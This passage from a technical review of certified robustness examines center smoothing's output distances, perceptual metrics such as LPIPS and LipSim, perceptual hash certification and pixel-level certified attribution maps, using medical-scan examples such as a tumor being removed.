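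A sum over pixels is harder to picture, so the table compares three changes to an example scan. The scan is 10 by 10 pixels, with a tumor of 2 by 2 pixels near the middle that is 0.5 brighter than its surroundings. A change of 0.02 is about 5 of 255 brightness steps.

| Change | Sum of absolute changes | Euclidean distance | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tumor disappears | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
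| Every pixel becomes 0.02 brighter | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Pixels become 0.02 brighter or darker in a checkerboard pattern | 2.0 | 0.2 | 7.2 |

The plain sum is the same for all three changes. Total variation distance is larger for the faint checkerboard than for the missing tumor. It also doesn't count the uniform brightening, which is reasonable for a holiday photograph but not for a CT scan, where brightness indicates how dense the tissue is. Euclidean distance is largest for the missing tumor because squaring emphasizes large changes, but changing every pixel by 0.1 would give the same distance as removing the tumor.

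Larger scans make this worse. In a scan of 320 by 320 pixels, removing a tumor of 10 by 10 pixels with the same contrast changes the plain sum by 50. A bound low enough to rule out that removal would limit the average change per pixel to about an eighth of a brightness step. Kumar and Goldstein cite attacks that make MRI reconstructions miss tumors, but a certified bound on a summed distance would rarely be small enough to rule out such attacks.

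A user can choose a better distance, such as the largest total absolute change inside any 2-by-2 window. The missing tumor then scores 2.0 and the other two changes score 0.08. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so center smoothing can use it. But a single bad window puts a noisy output far from the center, so $\hat R$ could be large for a network that makes occasional local errors.

### Perceptual distances

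LPIPS compares images by a network's internal features, so its values have no natural unit. *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that it credits to the original LPIPS paper: two images are generally similar if their distance is below 0.2, and the difference can be clearly visible above 0.3. The certified radius for BigGAN is ten times $\hat R$, so $\hat R$ would have to be below 0.02 to certify by this rule that the picture stays similar.

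The rule also assumes that LPIPS distances roughly match human judgements of similarity, and an attacker can break that assumption. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) used 12,227 sets of three small images, an original and two distorted copies, for which all the human judges agreed on which copy was closer to the original. One version of LPIPS gave the same ranking as the judges in 11,303 sets. Changing a single pixel of the closer copy reversed the LPIPS ranking in 82% of those sets. Before the change, the two LPIPS distances differed by 0.17 on average, so a single pixel can probably move some pairs across the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3.

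SSIM, an older formula that compares local image statistics, agreed with people less often (81% versus 92%), but the one-pixel attack reversed only 18% of its correct judgements. Croce and colleagues describe perceptual distances as "extremely brittle".

Ghildyal and Liu made images that look alike score as far apart. This kind of error can enlarge $\hat R$ and make a certificate pessimistic, but not misleading. Their experiments do not test the opposite error, in which two images that look different get a small distance. That error would be dangerous because an attack could then change the picture visibly while staying within the certified radius.

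*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) builds a perceptual distance with a proven limit on the first kind of error. It starts from DreamSim, which compares images by the cosine distance between their embeddings from several large networks. After an attack of Euclidean size 1.0 on 500 ImageNet photographs, the average DreamSim distance between the original and altered photographs was 0.6. LipSim replaces the large networks with a 1-Lipschitz one, so its embedding never moves further than the image does. If the embeddings have length 1, two images at a Euclidean distance of 0.3 have a LipSim distance of at most $0.3^2/2 = 0.045$.

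The researchers tested how often each distance agrees with people about which of two images is more like a third. DreamSim agreed 96.2% of the time on clean images, but only 0.9% after an attack of size 2.0. LipSim agreed 85.6% of the time on clean images and 72.2% after the attack. A version trained for more robustness agreed 82.9% of the time on clean images. For 66.4% of the images, its judgement was correct and proven to hold against attacks of size 0.14. At size 0.42, this fell to 23.5%.

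This proof does not rule out the dangerous error, which is a small distance between images that look different. A network that gives every image the same embedding is also 1-Lipschitz, and the distance it gives is always zero. Only the comparison with human judgements supports the claim that images with a small LipSim distance look alike, and on clean images LipSim matches those judgements less well than DreamSim does.

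The relaxed triangle inequality explains little of the looseness in center smoothing's bound for LPIPS, since avoiding it lowers the factor in the bound only from 10 to 9. Ghazanfari and colleagues, however, blame that inequality for making the bound for perceptual distances "excessively loose".

### Angles between embeddings

A cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, but whether that is large depends on what else the system stores. Suppose a new embedding points exactly at its stored reference. If the nearest other reference is 130 degrees away, turning the embedding by 60 degrees cannot make the system pick that other reference. If the other reference is 70 degrees away, any turn of more than 35 degrees could. In an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so a bound of 90 degrees allows the embedding to end up no closer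 to its original direction than a random one.

The largest angle between embeddings is also a poor measure of how scattered they are. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* notes that it need not be at its worst when the embeddings are evenly spread. Three vectors spaced evenly around a circle are 120 degrees apart, while two opposite vectors are 180 degrees apart. A model with one outlier opposite its other embeddings can therefore score worse than a model whose embeddings are evenly spread.

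### Stable, correct and secure

None of these distances compares the output with the truth. If a reconstruction network has learned to remove every small bright spot, it will probably remove a tumor from nearly every noisy copy. The outputs then agree closely, so the certified distance is small even though the tumor is missing.

The smoothing error does not show this problem either, because the base model makes the same mistake. It does measure how much the output changes when a user replaces the base model with the smoothed one. If the smoothing error is 3 and the certified radius is 12, the smoothed output for an attacked input is at most 15 from the base model's output for the clean input. A user has to add the two for each image separately, because the medians that Kumar and Goldstein plot may come from different images. A large smoothing error is not always bad, since the smoothed model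 may have corrected the base model's mistake.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They write mainly about classifiers, but several of their points also apply to certified distances. One is that a system certifies whatever input it receives, and an attacker may already have altered that input. A small certified radius is therefore not evidence that the input is clean.

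If an attacker changed the input by no more than the input radius, the certificate covers the original input too, so the original's output would have been within $\epsilon_2$ of the one the user sees. But the user cannot tell from the certificate whether the change was that small.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend withholding certificates from people without trusted access to the model. Center smoothing might reveal even more, since a sudden jump in the certified radius gives some indication of how large an attack has to be.

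Some argue that, for classifiers, the absence of a certificate is the only information a user can reliably act on. This does not carry over to center smoothing, where a large certified radius may only mean that the proof is loose.

Cullen and colleagues worry more broadly about "security theater", in which people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. They accept that certificates can improve security without completing it, but they still think complacency is likely. It could arise with face boxes because an overlap of 80% is easy to remember, while the limit on the attacker, a Euclidean change of at most 0.5, is much harder to picture.

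### Comparing with ordinary images

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified input radius of 2 means little without context, because all the other samples in a dataset might lie within that distance, or none of them might. The same applies to output distances. To show what DreamSim's values mean, Ghazanfari and colleagues present pairs of ordinary photographs that are as far apart under DreamSim as an original photograph and its attacked version. The attacked photographs look unchanged, but the two photographs in each ordinary pair show different things.

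A user of center smoothing could interpret the certified radius by comparing it with distances between known scans. If two scans of one patient on the same day are typically 30 apart, a certified radius of 20 is smaller than the usual variation between scans. However, a small tumor could vanish within a distance of 20. The user could therefore digitally remove a tumor from several scans and measure how far this moves each scan. If the certified radius is below all of these distances, an attack probably cannot erase a similar tumor completely, although it could still make the tumor fainter.

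### Certifying the decision

If the user knows what decision will follow from the output, randomized smoothing can certify that decision directly, as Seferis and colleagues did for harmful and harmless responses. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) does this for perceptual hashes, short codes that online services use to recognize known images even after small edits. An attacker might alter a banned image until its code no longer matches the stored one. The method adds noise to the comparison and takes a majority vote between "match" and "no match".

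The certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the same as for a two-class vote. If 90% of the noisy comparisons give a match ($p = 0.9$) and the noise level $\sigma$ is 0.25, no change smaller than 0.32 can turn the verdict into "no match". The method also invisibly alters the stored reference image to enlarge this radius.

Ignoring sampling error, a vote certifies the decision whenever center smoothing's distance does. If every output within $3\hat R$ of the center leads to the same decision, so do all the noisy outputs within $\hat R$, and their share is large enough to certify the vote's decision at the same input radius. The vote can also certify a decision when the outputs are widely scattered but all lead to it.

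Center smoothing has the advantage when nobody has chosen the decision in advance, or when several people will use the same output for different purposes.

### Certifying each pixel

A third option is to show which parts of an output are stable. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) does this for attribution maps. It calls earlier bounds on the similarity of whole maps, including those of Wang and Kong, "non-interpretable". A single number cannot show which pixels are stable or be displayed as a map, and a few unstable pixels can make it useless. Center smoothing's certified radius has the same limitations because it is also a single number.

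Their method works in three steps:

1. Compute the attribution map for a noisy copy of the image and label the top $K$% of its pixels important and the rest unimportant.
2. Repeat this for 100 noisy copies at a noise level of 0.15.
3. Certify a pixel if the samples show that one label has a probability above 75%. Otherwise, leave the pixel undecided.

By the Gaussian bound, a label with a probability above 75% keeps its majority under any change smaller than $0.15 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.75)$, or about 0.10. A change of that size, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, moves each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step.

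The researchers tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images that two of the classifiers recognized with high confidence. When they computed the maps at full resolution, most methods that trace the prediction back through the network had almost no certified pixels on ResNet-18. The exception was LRP, which passes the prediction's score backwards layer by layer. Only RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, did better than LRP. But RISE uses 6,000 random masks for each map, so 100 noisy maps require 600,000 runs of the classifier.

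Maps from the network's final layer are coarser and were generally more stable. On ResNet-18, two gradient methods had some of the highest certification rates for these maps, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. This became clear in a test that placed four images of different classes in a square and checked whether the certified important pixels fell in the correct image. The two methods did about as well as chance, while LRP, RISE and a related masking method were almost always right when $K$ was 10%. Reporting such a test next to the certificates would also help users of center smoothing, because it would identify models whose outputs are stable but useless.

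Attribution maps are easy to reduce to two labels, but a scan has many brightness levels, so median smoothing could instead certify a range for each pixel. At $h = 1$, that range runs from the 15.9th to the 84.1st percentile of the values the pixel takes under noise. If the range is 0.6 to 0.8 for the tumor's pixels and 0.1 to 0.3 for those around it, the tumor is certain to stay brighter than its surroundings.

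### Pixels or whole images

Kumar and Goldstein objected that the uncertainty of separate pixel certificates adds up. In Anani and colleagues' settings, for example, certifying one pixel with 99.9% confidence requires at least 89 of the 100 noisy maps to agree on its label. A simple correction that makes the confidence apply to all 50,176 pixels together raises that minimum to 96.

More samples reduce this problem. When the researchers raised the required probability from 75% to 95%, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every method. No pixel could have passed with 100 samples, because a pixel with a true probability of 95% gets the same label all 100 times in 0.6% of cases, which is more than the permitted 0.1%.

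More samples cannot help when an attack could change each pixel separately but not all of them together. Suppose a segmentation network marks 1,000 pixels as part of an organ on every noisy copy, and also marks each of 200 edge pixels, independently, on 5% of the copies. At $h = 2$, an attack could cause any one edge pixel to be marked on up to 64% of copies, so all 200 stay undecided. If all of them flipped, the overlap with the clean output would fall to 83%. But a typical noisy copy includes only about 10 of them, so nearly all the copies are close to the center, and center smoothing guarantees an overlap of about 95%.

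With noisier edges, the pixel certificates can give the stronger guarantee. If each edge pixel joins on 30% of the copies and $h$ is 1, the pixel certificates still guarantee 83%, while center smoothing guarantees about 78% because of its factor of three. The pixel certificates also limit any change to the edge.
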